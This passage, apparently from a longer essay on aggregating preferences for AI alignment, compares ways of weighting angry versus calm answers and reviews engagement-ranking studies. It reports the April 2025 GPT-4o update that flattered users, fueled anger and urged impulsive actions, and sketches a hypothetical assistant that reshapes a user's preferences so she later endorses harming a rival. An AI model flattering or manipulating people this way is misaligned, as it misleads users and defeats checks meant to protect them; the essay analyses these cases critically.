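Reflection sometimes improves what people want and sometimes only changes it, so a rule that counts only reflective goals may exclude goals that were no worse than the ones it keeps. The organisers could instead give people's angry answers less weight. How much difference this makes depends partly on how they combine the answers one person gives at different times.

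### Three residents and one rule

Suppose Nora's town is considering a rule that would ban traders from the market for life if they lie about a competitor. The organisers phone three residents at ten random moments each and ask them to score the rule from 0 to 10. All three score it 9 when they are angry. When they are calm, Ana scores it 2, Ben 4 and Cara 8. Ana is calm for nine of her ten calls, Ben for five and Cara for only one.

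The organisers want a single score as close as possible to the ones people gave, which is CAV's similarity criterion on a very small scale. Suppose they measure closeness by squared distance and give each answer $s_i$ a weight $w_i$. They are then looking for the $x$ that minimises

$$\sum_i w_i (x-s_i)^2.$$

The derivative is $2\sum_i w_i(x-s_i)$, which is zero when

$$x=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

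The best compromise is therefore a weighted mean, and the organisers only have to choose the weights.

With no filter, all thirty answers count equally. Ana's add up to $9\times 2+9=27$, Ben's to $5\times 4+5\times 9=65$, and Cara's to $8+9\times 9=89$. The total is 181, so the average is 6.03.

A reflection filter drops the fifteen angry answers. If the organisers pool the rest, they get

$$\frac{9\times 2+5\times 4+1\times 8}{15}=\frac{46}{15}\approx 3.07.$$

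This is about half the unfiltered score, partly because the anger has been removed and partly because Cara now counts for less. Ana now supplies nine of the fifteen answers and Cara supplies one, so Cara's share of the result has fallen from a third to a fifteenth.

To keep the shares equal, the organisers can average each person's calm answers first and then average the three people, which gives $(2+4+8)/3\approx 4.67$.

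Finally, they can keep the angry answers at half weight and still count people equally. Ben's score is then

$$\frac{5\times 4+\tfrac12\times 5\times 9}{5+\tfrac12\times 5}=\frac{42.5}{7.5}\approx 5.67.$$

The same calculation gives $22.5/9.5\approx 2.37$ for Ana and $48.5/5.5\approx 8.82$ for Cara, and the average of the three is 5.62.

| Method | Ana | Ben | Cara | Cara's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
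| No filter | 2.70 | 6.50 | 8.90 | 1/3 | 6.03 |
| Calm answers, pooled | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 1/15 | 3.07 |
| Calm answers, averaged within each person first | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 1/3 | 4.67 |
| Angry answers at half weight, people equal | 2.37 | 5.67 | 8.82 | 1/3 | 5.62 |

Excluding anger while still counting each person equally lowers the result by 1.37. Pooling the answers lowers it by another 1.60, so pooling has a larger effect than the exclusion. Goertzel doesn't specify which method he means, but a programmer who took his wording of the filter literally would probably pool the answers.

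Nine answers reveal Ana's calm view more precisely than one answer reveals Cara's, which is a good reason to phone Cara again. But the difference in precision is a poor defense of pooling, because pooling counts Ana nine times.

Even with equal shares, exclusion can let a single phone call change the result a lot. If the organisers had phoned Cara an hour later and found her angry for the tenth time, exclusion would have left her with no answers, and the result would have fallen from 4.67 to 3, the average of Ana and Ben. With half weights, the same call would have moved the result from 5.62 to 5.68.

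Half weights do little to reduce anger's share of the score for people who are usually angry. Cara's falls only from 90 to 82 per cent, while Ben's falls from a half to a third. If the organisers instead fixed anger's share at a third for everybody, Ana's single angry call would count for a third of her score, and the overall result would be 6.11, which is higher than with no filter.

The best compromise also depends on how the organisers measure distance. If they use ordinary distance, it is a median. With no filter, any score from 8 to 9 is equally good. Pooling the calm answers gives 2, and averaging them within each person first gives 4. Giving angry answers half weight also gives 4, the same result as ignoring them and averaging each person's calm answers first.

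### Anger that fits the facts

So far, the example has treated anger as interference that makes an answer worse. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) argues that anger can be the right response to the way things are, even when it does no good. The paper opens with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union, where James Baldwin described what slavery and segregation had taken from black Americans. William F. Buckley Jr., a conservative editor, replied that their situation was dreadful but that anger would only make it worse.

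Srinivasan accepts, for the sake of argument, that anger often makes things worse, and asks whether it might still be *apt*, or fitting. Ben's anger is apt only if there is a real moral violation, he knows about it, he is angry about the violation itself rather than using it as an excuse, and his anger is in proportion. Srinivasan's example of disproportion is a lifelong fury at someone who lied about enjoying your cooking. Srinivasan doesn't present these conditions as a complete analysis, and they aren't very demanding. She compares them to the conditions for knowledge, which people can meet without being perfect reasoners.

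On this view, apt anger is valuable in roughly the way that appreciating beauty is. Someone could hold all the correct moral beliefs and always do her duty, but feel nothing when she sees an injustice. She would do nothing wrong, yet she would seem to lack something. Angry people also call on others to recognise the wrong.

If you ask why a woman is angry, you may want to know what justifies her anger or what caused it. Srinivasan points out that people who dismiss her as shrill answer only the question about causes. Organisers who discard Ben's 9 because his pulse is up do something similar, though without the contempt, because they explain his answer without considering whether he had a reason for it.

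Martha Nussbaum takes nearly the opposite view. In *Transitional Anger* (2015), she argues that anger is irrational because it rests on either magical thinking or bad values. As Srinivasan explains the argument, Nussbaum thinks that anger involves wanting the offender to suffer, either because the angry person imagines that this will somehow undo the harm (magical thinking) or because they want to lower the offender's standing relative to their own (bad values). Nussbaum makes one exception, for what she calls Transition-Anger. Roux (2025), in *Calm Down, You'll Make it Worse*, describes it as closer to a compassionate hope for improvement, and says Nussbaum wants angry people to move on to it as quickly as they can.

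Srinivasan replies that anger doesn't have to include a wish for revenge. If a friend betrays you, you may want her to understand how much she hurt you. That understanding may be painful for her, but an unrelated pain, such as a broken leg, wouldn't satisfy you.

Even if Nussbaum is right, her argument doesn't give the organisers much reason to filter by mood. If Ben supports the lifetime ban because he imagines it will undo the damage, they could correct that false belief. If he wants to see a liar humbled, they could exclude that wish for its content, as Harsanyi would, but they would then have to exclude it on Ben's calm days too. Whether people ought to feel anger is also a different question from whether their angry answers should count. In *Aptness Isn't Enough*, Paytas (2022) argues that we should give up even fitting anger, which involves an accurate view of a wrong. One could accept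 that as advice on how to live and still think it unfair to ignore citizens who haven't managed to give up anger.

But Srinivasan's argument doesn't justify Ben's score of 9 either. He may be right to be angry about the lie and still want far too harsh a penalty for it. If he mainly wants the liar to admit what he did, a lifetime ban won't give him that. The organisers would learn more by asking him what he wants done than by asking him to score one rule.

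If organisers counted anger only when it was apt, they would have to decide who was right, so they would no longer be applying a neutral test of people's states of mind. Srinivasan emphasises in *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2025), an interview about her paper, that plenty of anger isn't apt. She thinks some Trump voters are angry about losing things to which nobody has a right, while others are angry about real economic insecurity but blame the wrong people. Many of those voters would presumably say the same about her own side. Discounting all anger by the same amount is cruder, but it doesn't require organisers to take sides.

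### People who are seldom calm

In a 1961 radio interview that Srinivasan quotes, Baldwin said that to be black in America and relatively conscious was to be "in a rage almost all the time". Suppose Cara is in a similar position. Rivals have twice driven her out of business with lies, and the council did nothing either time. She is angry in nine calls out of ten because she has more to be angry about than Ana does. If the organisers pool only the calm answers, the people with the worst grievances will tend to have the least say.

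Srinivasan uses the term *affective injustice* for the position of someone who has to choose between being aptly angry and improving their situation. She describes this further injustice to people already wronged as "a sort of psychic tax". A reflection filter would add to the injustice, since Cara's views would count only if she calmed down.

The organisers might answer that she can feel as angry as she likes, provided she is calm when they phone. Srinivasan considers a similar defence of Buckley, that he objected only to people acting angrily, but doubts that feeling and behaviour can be separated so easily. In the interview with Law, she says that behaving angrily is part of what it is to feel angry. Nonviolent movements have taught their members to stay outwardly calm even when assaulted, but this takes a lot of training and is easier in a group, so perhaps a filter would favour people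 who belong to a well-organised campaign over people who are angry on their own. Roux makes a related argument against Nussbaum, that the demand to move on to Transition-Anger is itself an affective injustice.

For Cara as described, though, most of the unfairness comes from pooling. Her calm score is 8 and her angry score is 9, so she loses very little if her anger is excluded, as long as she keeps her third of the result. Baldwin also had goals he had reflected on. He told the interviewer that a writer has to control the rage and show people that any person's suffering is universal, and a filter would count that aim.

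The case is different if someone is calm because she has given up. Suppose Cara made her one calm call on a morning when she had decided that the council would never enforce any rule, and she scored the ban 1. If the organisers exclude angry answers and keep people equal, only that score counts for her, and the result is 2.33. If they give angry answers half weight instead, the result is 5.19. When someone is rarely calm, her calm answers may be less representative of her views than her angry ones.

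### Preferences in agony

A filter meant to exclude goals formed in rage or mania would also exclude those of people in severe pain. A man awake at night with kidney stones isn't in a reflective frame of mind. Asked what the hospital should spend its money on, he will probably say pain relief at night, though a month later he may care more about the car park.

In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, an essay on whether ethics should aim at happiness or at satisfying preferences, Tomasik considers an extreme case. Most people would accept a second of torture in return for endless bliss, but if the torture were bad enough, they might refuse the trade while it lasted, no matter how much pleasure they were offered. Tomasik thinks we should take this refusal seriously. Being in pain doesn't always make people refuse such trades, since we accept mild pain for mild pleasure even while feeling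 the pain. The refusal therefore seems to reflect how bad the worst suffering is.

He also argues that someone's response during an experience should arguably count most when we work out what they prefer about it, since predictions and memories can both be wrong. This is another example of the hot-cold empathy gap, but in the case of agony, the calm self makes the mistake.

Unlike the man with kidney stones, who is judging his own pain while he feels it, Ben is judging what should happen to someone else. Anger doesn't help him imagine what it is like for a trader to lose a livelihood for life, though it may well help him appreciate how bad it is to be the victim of a lie. If so, his angry answers are good evidence of how serious the injury was, but poor evidence of what the penalty should be.

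Pain can also make people careless about everything else. The man might agree to close the children's ward if it got him morphine ten minutes sooner. And if one person's preference has no upper limit, it may outweigh all the finite preferences of everyone else. Tomasik discusses someone who says he would not accept a second of torture for any amount of bliss. Taken literally, this preference is infinite. Tomasik would count it as extremely strong but finite, so that a vast amount of pleasure could outweigh it.

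Scores from 0 to 10 have the opposite problem. Suppose a patient scores night-time pain relief 3 in nine calm calls and 10 in the one call when he is in agony. His average is 3.7, even though every answer counts in full. Random sampling weights agony by how long it lasts, which is too little if an hour of it matters more than a pleasant week. So including these answers wouldn't be enough. The organisers would have to give them extra weight, or ask people in pain directly about pain relief.

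### Averaging across a person's selves

Philosophers have studied a similar problem with changes that last much longer than a mood. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks how people should make decisions when they expect their values to change. He became interested in the question partly because he had spent years deciding whether to adopt a child and had seen friends' values change when they became parents.

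One of his examples is Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign now, but he knows that after he retires he will want his children to have the money. Another is Blandine, who wanted to be a musician for years and has suddenly lost interest in music. On the same day, some friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. It isn't obvious that her earlier wish to be a musician should get no weight.

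Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person's past, present and future selves like a group of people and combine their utilities in a weighted average. He devotes the second half of the book to the weights, including whether past selves should get any and whether more distant future selves should get less.

If angry Ben gets a weight of $\alpha$ and calm Ben gets the rest, Ben's score for the lifetime ban is

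$$4(1-\alpha)+9\alpha=4+5\alpha.$$

If the two selves are weighted by how often they appear, angry Ben's weight $\alpha$ is a half and the score is 6.5. If angry answers count half as much, $\alpha$ is a third and the score is 5.67. A reflection filter sets $\alpha$ to zero. The filter is therefore an extreme setting of Pettigrew's weights, and anyone who wants it has to explain why angry Ben should get no weight. Because he will return next week, he is a more persistent self than Blandine the musician.

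The weights are meaningful only if the two selves use the scale in the same way, and Pettigrew spends a chapter on whether we can compare utilities between selves. Suppose the town could ban liars for six months instead. Calm Ben scores this 6, and angry Ben scores it 3. With equal weights, the lifetime ban wins with an average of 6.5, against 4.5 for the milder ban. But angry people may use more extreme numbers. If the organisers rescale each self's scores so that its favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0, the two bans tie, and the milder one wins if angry Ben gets even slightly less weight than calm Ben.

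A decision can also change which selves there will be. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel. She will wish she hadn't if she writes it, because doing so will raise her literary standards, but if she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. The lifetime ban could put Ben in the same position. If the town adopts it and traders stop lying, he may be angry only one day in ten, and his average score for the ban will fall to 4.5. If the town rejects it, he will still be angry half the time and his average will stay at 6.5. Averaging doesn't resolve this, because the organisers still have to decide which future to take the weights from.

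### Ranking only what every mood agrees on

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a rule that uses no weights. In standard economics, choosing $x$ over $y$ reveals a preference for $x$, but this inference fails when a person's choice changes with the circumstances. They describe a choice by the available options and the conditions in which the person chooses, such as the time, the wording or the default. Other economists call these conditions *frames*. Under Bernheim and Rangel's stricter rule, $x$ ranks above $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever the frame.

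The resulting ranking has gaps, but it can't contain a cycle. Suppose it ranked $a$ above $b$, $b$ above $c$, and $c$ above $a$. Someone choosing from all three would pick at least one of them. The option ranked above their pick would also have been available, so the rule would not have ranked that option higher. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their rule settles as many comparisons as any rule can without overruling a choice the person has made.

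Ben picks the lifetime ban when angry and the six-month ban when calm. If his mood counts as a frame, the rule ranks neither ban above the other. His angry wish therefore can't secure the lifetime ban, but it stops the organisers from recording that he prefers the six-month one. If he would choose either ban over doing nothing, whatever his mood, the rule can still rank both above doing nothing.

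This seems fair to both sides of a divided person. Under some conditions, the rule is the same as treating each frame as a separate self and calling something an improvement only if every self agrees. But it ignores how often the person is in each frame. If Ana prefers the six-month ban in nine calls and the lifetime ban in one, she has no unambiguous ranking either. If Cara prefers the lifetime ban in both moods, she is the only resident who has one. If the organisers then used only unambiguous rankings, Cara, who is nearly always angry, would decide for everyone.

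Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that if they included every situation, people might contradict themselves so often that their choices would be almost useless as a guide. They therefore allow analysts to discard choices made in suspect situations, such as ones that confuse or manipulate the person. If the organisers discard the choices Ben makes when angry, he ranks the six-month ban above the lifetime one, but the organisers are then using a reflection filter again.

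Bernheim and Rangel want a rigorous justification for every deletion, but their framework doesn't determine whether to delete a choice. Their example is someone who chooses one thing a day in advance and another at the time. Some people would trust the earlier choice because the person wasn't yet tempted, while others would trust the later one because they think people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment. The pattern of choices can't show which view is right, or resolve the disagreement between calm Ben and angry Ben.

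Bernheim and Rangel's treatment of hunger is more helpful, especially for the man with kidney stones. They would treat hunger as part of the outcome rather than as a frame, so a meal when you are hungry and a meal when you are full are different options. One way they suggest to tell a frame from part of the outcome is to imagine that somebody else makes the decision. The man will be in pain whoever orders the morphine, so his pain belongs to the outcome. His lack of interest in morphine next month doesn't contradict his wish for it tonight, because by then he is considering morphine without pain. But if the council decides about the ban on Ben's behalf, his mood when the phone rang is no longer part of the decision. His anger therefore looks more like a frame, though Bernheim and Rangel accept that different analysts may classify such cases differently.

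### Counting whatever guides action

Oesterheld's rule is much more inclusive. In his paper on distant civilisations, he argues that if they reason as we do, respecting their values makes it more likely that they respect ours, so he has to decide which of their preferences to respect. People often separate moral preferences from ordinary ones, such as liking bananas more than carrots, but he says a wish for revenge is hard to classify. Other writers separate "mammalian" values, which we share with other animals, from those that come from human thought and culture.

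Oesterheld thinks these distinctions are unnecessary, and that we should count every preference that guides a person's actions and ignore the rest. When he chooses between two actions, he by definition takes the one that better suits the preferences that guide him. If he counts only other people's action-guiding preferences, others who reason similarly will do the same with his. His own action-guiding preferences would favour that arrangement, so he will choose it.

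Under this rule, Ben's angry wish counts if he would act on it, for instance by voting for the ban or signing a petition. If he would only fume for an hour, it doesn't count. The rule therefore also excludes some goals, but it does so based on whether people would act on them, regardless of mood.

This rule would be hard to apply to Ben. In a footnote, Oesterheld says that people's choices may not reveal their preferences when they act from weakness of will, such as when they procrastinate or break a diet. Voting for a harsh rule in a temper could be another example. His argument assumes that whoever agrees to the arrangement has one set of guiding preferences. But calm Ben and angry Ben would each want others to count the preferences that guide him in that state. The argument applies equally well to both, so it gives no reason to favor either.

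Tomasik gives a reason to count even the wishes that lose. He compares the brain to an electorate, in which some parts vote to go to sleep and others vote to stay up and answer a message. If staying up wins by 55 per cent to 45, the person wants to stay up, but only slightly. Their behaviour alone doesn't show how close the vote was. On this view, Ben's anger should count somewhat even on days when he controls it. Tomasik worries, however, that outsiders who claim to know better than people themselves what their brains want could easily be wrong, or could abuse that power.

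### Making it easier to object than to demand

CEV, in which an AI acts on what people would want if they were wiser, includes another way to limit an angry wish without excluding it. Yudkowsky says it should be easier to counter agreement than to create it, and that the AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'"

Counting opposition more heavily than support could protect Ben's neighbours from his anger. If 5 is a neutral score for the lifetime ban, each point above it is support and each point below it is opposition. Over the thirty calls, Ana gives 4 points of support, Ben 20 and Cara 39, for a total of 63. Ana also gives 27 points of opposition and Ben 5, for a total of 32. If the organisers count support and opposition equally, the ban passes easily. If they count opposition double, it fails by 64 to 63, even though every angry answer still counts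 in full. Yudkowsky doesn't specify how much more opposition should count, and he would apply the idea to people's extrapolated wishes, so Ben's wishes would have changed before they were counted.

People can turn most demands into objections by rewording them. Instead of demanding that every liar lose his stall for life, Ben could say that he objects to liars ever trading in the market again. Yudkowsky's version partly avoids this problem because the support a wish needs depends on how many possible futures it would rule out. An objection to someone burning down the bakery rules out very few, so it needs little support. Ben's demand needs much more because, however he phrases it, it rules out nearly all the ways the town could deal with a lie.

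A bigger problem is that the rule favours whatever already exists. Suppose the lifetime ban is already in force, and Ana proposes to repeal it. The angry answers are now objections, so their 63 points are doubled to 126, against her 32. The rule would also work against people whose anger is apt. Baldwin was asking for large changes, while those who liked the country as it was only had to object. Giving objections extra weight protects people from a furious majority, but it can also make it harder for people to change an unjust arrangement that angers them.

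## What happens when a system learns from people's momentary reactions?

Organisers who phoned residents at random moments would have to pay for every call. Social media companies get similar information free, because people react to posts all day in whatever mood they are in. Software then uses those reactions to choose what to show next. A click doesn't show what mood Nora was in, so a post she opens in a fury counts as much as one she opens calmly.

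Social media companies call momentary reactions such as clicking, liking, replying and lingering *engagement*. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. A feed differs from CAV because each user gets a different one, but it is one of the few places where anyone can see the results when a system learns from millions of reactions without accounting for the state people were in.

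### Angry posts on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested what Twitter's ranking added to people's feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them and hid the tweets during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. They needed this second set as a baseline because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking.

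Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they said whether it was political, what its author seemed to feel, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

The tweets that Twitter's ranking selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. In the paper's earlier version, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published under the same title, 62 per cent of the political tweets that the ranking selected expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other political side. In the chronological feed, the figures were 52 and 38 per cent. Most of the anger therefore came from accounts people had chosen to follow, and the ranking raised the share of angry political tweets by about ten percentage points.

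Users rated the tweets in Twitter's ranked feed 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological feed, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Both differences are small. Still, Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted to read about politics.

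Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from each person's answers. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person didn't want more. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this feed were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's.

However, almost all of the hostility that disappeared had been aimed at the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and the feed contained fewer tweets by political opponents. Twitter's ranking was better than the alternatives at including opponents, who wrote 16 per cent of the political tweets it chose, compared with 11 per cent in the chronological feed.

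People apparently approve of some of the hostility they react to. An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference showed people less from their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, whereas other kinds of favouritism may be more automatic. If so, a reflection filter would do little about partisan hostility, just as it would about Gerard's wish to take children from parents who leave his church.

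The third feed had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had picked half of them. Readers might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

A bigger limitation for the question of moods is that people rated each tweet straight after reading it, when it might still have been annoying them. The experiment compares what people do with what they say they want, and both could come from the same mood.

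### When a reply counts as a vote

A newer study suggests one way a ranking system could misread people. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values of 715 American X users with the values expressed in their feeds. They used a standard list of 19 values, including tradition, caring and the preservation of nature, and had a language model label the posts.

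People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The average correlation between how highly people ranked the 19 values and how often those accounts expressed them was 0.30. But X's ranking tended to promote values that people cared less about. The correlation between how highly people ranked the values and how strongly X promoted them was −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

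The explanation may be that people react to posts for different reasons. The posts they liked or reposted generally fitted their values. Posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, probably because people often reply to argue. Yet X's ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, if no other reaction counted, a post that Nora has a 1 per cent chance of replying to would score 0.27 and outrank a post she has a 20 per cent chance of liking, which would score 0.20. If she replies to argue, X may then show her more posts that she is likely to argue with.

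The evidence for this loop is thin. The 961 personal reactions came from 149 people, and under 7 per cent were replies. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether replying causes the mismatch. But the difference between likes and replies is useful to anyone designing a filter, because choosing which reactions to count may bring the filter closer to people's considered values without measuring anyone's mood.

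### Two selves and a bowl of potato chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a company could make the same mistake even if it cared only about its users, and not about the advertising money it earns when they stay longer. The paper compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills the bowl to be kind, although the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

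One model divides a user into two selves. The impulsive self goes on to the next item whenever the current one is tempting. The thoughtful self decides whether to open the app, and whether to stay when the current item isn't tempting.

While the thoughtful self is interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ to her on average. For each item, she also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she stays interested with probability $q$. Each item tempts the impulsive self with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*.

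A session therefore has two parts. The user first sees $1/(1-q)$ items on average while she is interested, and gains $\bar v-W$ from each. She then sees another $p/(1-p)$ items, on average, because she can't tear herself away, and loses $W$ on each. The expected length of the session and its expected value to her are

$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad S=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

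If $S$ would be negative, the thoughtful self never opens the app and both numbers are zero. Suppose $W$ is 1 and $\bar v$ is 2.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items seen | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| As tempting as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same session length, but one session is worth 10 to the user and the other is worth nothing. A company that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If the company makes the content in the third row any more tempting, the user stops visiting. It will look to the company as if one of its keenest users quit without warning.

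In this model, making posts somewhat more tempting can leave the user better off if the more tempting posts are also more worthwhile.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the thoughtful self should have the final say, so their model can't show that it should. They treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's actual ones and the impulsive self as an obstacle. Someone who thinks both selves should count would reject the last column of the table. The model does show that anyone who sides with the thoughtful self needs information other than the length of a session. This includes well-meaning outsiders, such as the makers of a browser plug-in that reorders a feed based on what its user has clicked on.

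### The flattering update to ChatGPT

Chatbot users can rate a reply by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are a more explicit signal than lingering, but they may have contributed to a failure in April 2025 at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

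The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the relevant stage of training, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update described in the paper added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI wrote that the resulting model not only flattered users but was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

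Suppose Nora had described the rumour to ChatGPT on the evening she heard about the rats. She might well have given a thumbs-up to a reply saying that the man deserved to lose his house, but might not have given one to a reply suggesting that she sleep on it. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, and they all got the same default personality. In that way the update was closer than any feed to what CAV would produce, a single result from many people's reactions.

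Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model, and they seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The thumbs-up signal probably wasn't the only cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future.

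Asking people for their opinion isn't enough to avoid this problem, because even a deliberate judgment like a thumbs-up can reflect a momentary reaction. It also matters when they answer. But waiting to measure long-term satisfaction has a weakness too, because someone who has enjoyed a year of flattery may be very satisfied with it.

### Learning from a conversation

Another approach is to help people think before a system learns from them. Blair and colleagues designed conversations to do this, and the conversations made their system better at predicting what people thought afterwards.

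First, the system groups similar examples of an AI agent's behaviour and shows the user a typical one from each group. In the study about picking apples, users said whether each example was respectful and why. Next, a language model suggests other features to consider, and the user can start again if the suggestions have changed their mind. Finally, the user judges the example whose predicted label is least certain. If the predicted probabilities are 0.55 for "respectful" and 0.45 for "disrespectful", the uncertainty is $1-|0.55-0.45|=0.9$ out of a possible 1.

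The record of this conversation then serves as the user's personal *reward model*, the part of a training system that scores behaviour. A language model reads the record and judges new examples as that user would. The conversation took about 16 minutes on average in the apple study and 18 in the study of self-driving cars.

In the apple study, the personal models were 68 per cent accurate, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Blair and colleagues also trained a conventional neural network on all 21 participants' answers together, and it scored 48 per cent, no better than guessing. The combined model failed because people meant such different things by "respectful". Participants mentioned 12 features of the agent's behaviour, and only one pair relied on the same set.

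The results for self-driving cars were less favourable. People agreed more about cars, and a conventional network trained on everyone's answers reached 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the personal models. The network needed 30 examples from each person, while the conversations needed only six. Reflective conversations therefore seem most useful when people disagree and there is little data about each of them.

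Seven of the 21 people in the first study and one of the nine in the second went back to revise their answers. In interviews after the apple study, several people said that features the system suggested had changed their idea of respect. They may have noticed something they already cared about, or gone along with a plausible suggestion.

### Could a system pass the test by changing the person?

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems inevitably affect what people want, so designers should decide which changes are acceptable. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch, and they report no experiments.

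In their notation, $\theta_t$ stands for a person's preferences at time $t$, from passing urges to lasting values, and $\tau$ stands for the whole course of events up to a final time $T$. One of their conditions is *reflective endorsement*. It requires the person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by her final preferences, to stay below a limit:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)\le\varepsilon.$$

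Dissatisfaction is high if the person, looking back, would prefer some other course of events that was readily available.

On its own, this condition is easy to satisfy by changing the person. Suppose an AI assistant helps Nora ruin her rival in January, then spends the rest of the year reminding her how badly he treated her. By December she is glad she did it, so the assistant satisfies the condition.

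The condition doesn't require the final preferences to be calm either. If $T$ falls on an evening when Nora is furious, the preferences she has that evening become the standard. Kanwal and Tran mention the option of requiring endorsement over a period of time instead, which would at least include some calm days.

Other conditions are meant to prevent manipulation. One of these, *epistemic integrity*, forbids a system from increasing the factual errors on which a person's preferences depend. This would stop the assistant from lying to Nora, but perhaps not from telling her only the true facts that make her rival look bad.

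*Bounded influence* would do more. It limits the gap between the person's expected preferences and those she would have under some baseline, such as a system that interferes as little as possible. Suppose we score the punishment Nora wants from 0 to 10, and by December she would want a 2 without the assistant and an 8 with it. A limit of 1 on the gap would rule the assistant out. It would still allow an assistant that pushed her from 2 to 3, and if that push were enough to turn her regret into mild approval, that assistant would pass both conditions.

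The formula also has a loophole because it compares averages. If the assistant is equally likely to move Nora to 0 or to 4, her expected score is still 2, so the measured influence is zero even though the assistant changes her either way. Measuring the distance on each possible path and then averaging would fix this, giving a result of 2. Kanwal and Tran also intend to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits only the gap at each moment. It would let Nora swing from one end of the permitted range to the other in a day.

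The choice of baseline is harder to fix. For a teaching system, Kanwal and Tran suggest the right comparison might be a human tutor, who is supposed to change people. They also accept that a baseline of not intervening works badly when someone's existing preferences involve addiction or violence. Someone has to decide which changes count as improvements, because the mathematics doesn't determine this.

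One could avoid the decision by requiring every version of the person to approve. Carroll and colleagues, whose work Kanwal and Tran build on, propose accepting only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. The January plan would fail because the calm Nora objects to it. But this rule has the same drawback as ranking only what every mood agrees on. Kanwal and Tran think a system following it would often do nothing.

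### Reliance that people would endorse

At least one company has adopted a standard of this kind. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave and that it uses in training them. Anthropic writes there that acceptable forms of reliance on Claude are "those that a person would endorse on reflection".

For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so relying on Claude is fine. It is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel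 compelled to.

The word "would" makes this a form of strong reflection, since Claude has to predict a judgment the person may never make. But the prediction is usually modest. A man who has said he wants to learn programming would probably agree at once that Claude should teach him, which Yudkowsky would call a short distance.

Anthropic doesn't specify whether the person should reflect before or after coming to rely on Claude, and the answers could differ. Someone who has relied on a chatbot for a year may endorse an arrangement that would have worried them at the start. Other parts of the constitution reduce this danger, because Anthropic describes flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive. Anthropic also warns against paternalism and moralising, and wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. The standard concerns how Claude should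 treat one person at a time, so it doesn't cover how to combine the wishes of many.

### Who decides which reactions are reflective?

All these methods require someone, usually at the company, to decide which reactions represent people best. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that filters on preferences always depend on outside judgments that a designer has to supply, such as what counts as full information.

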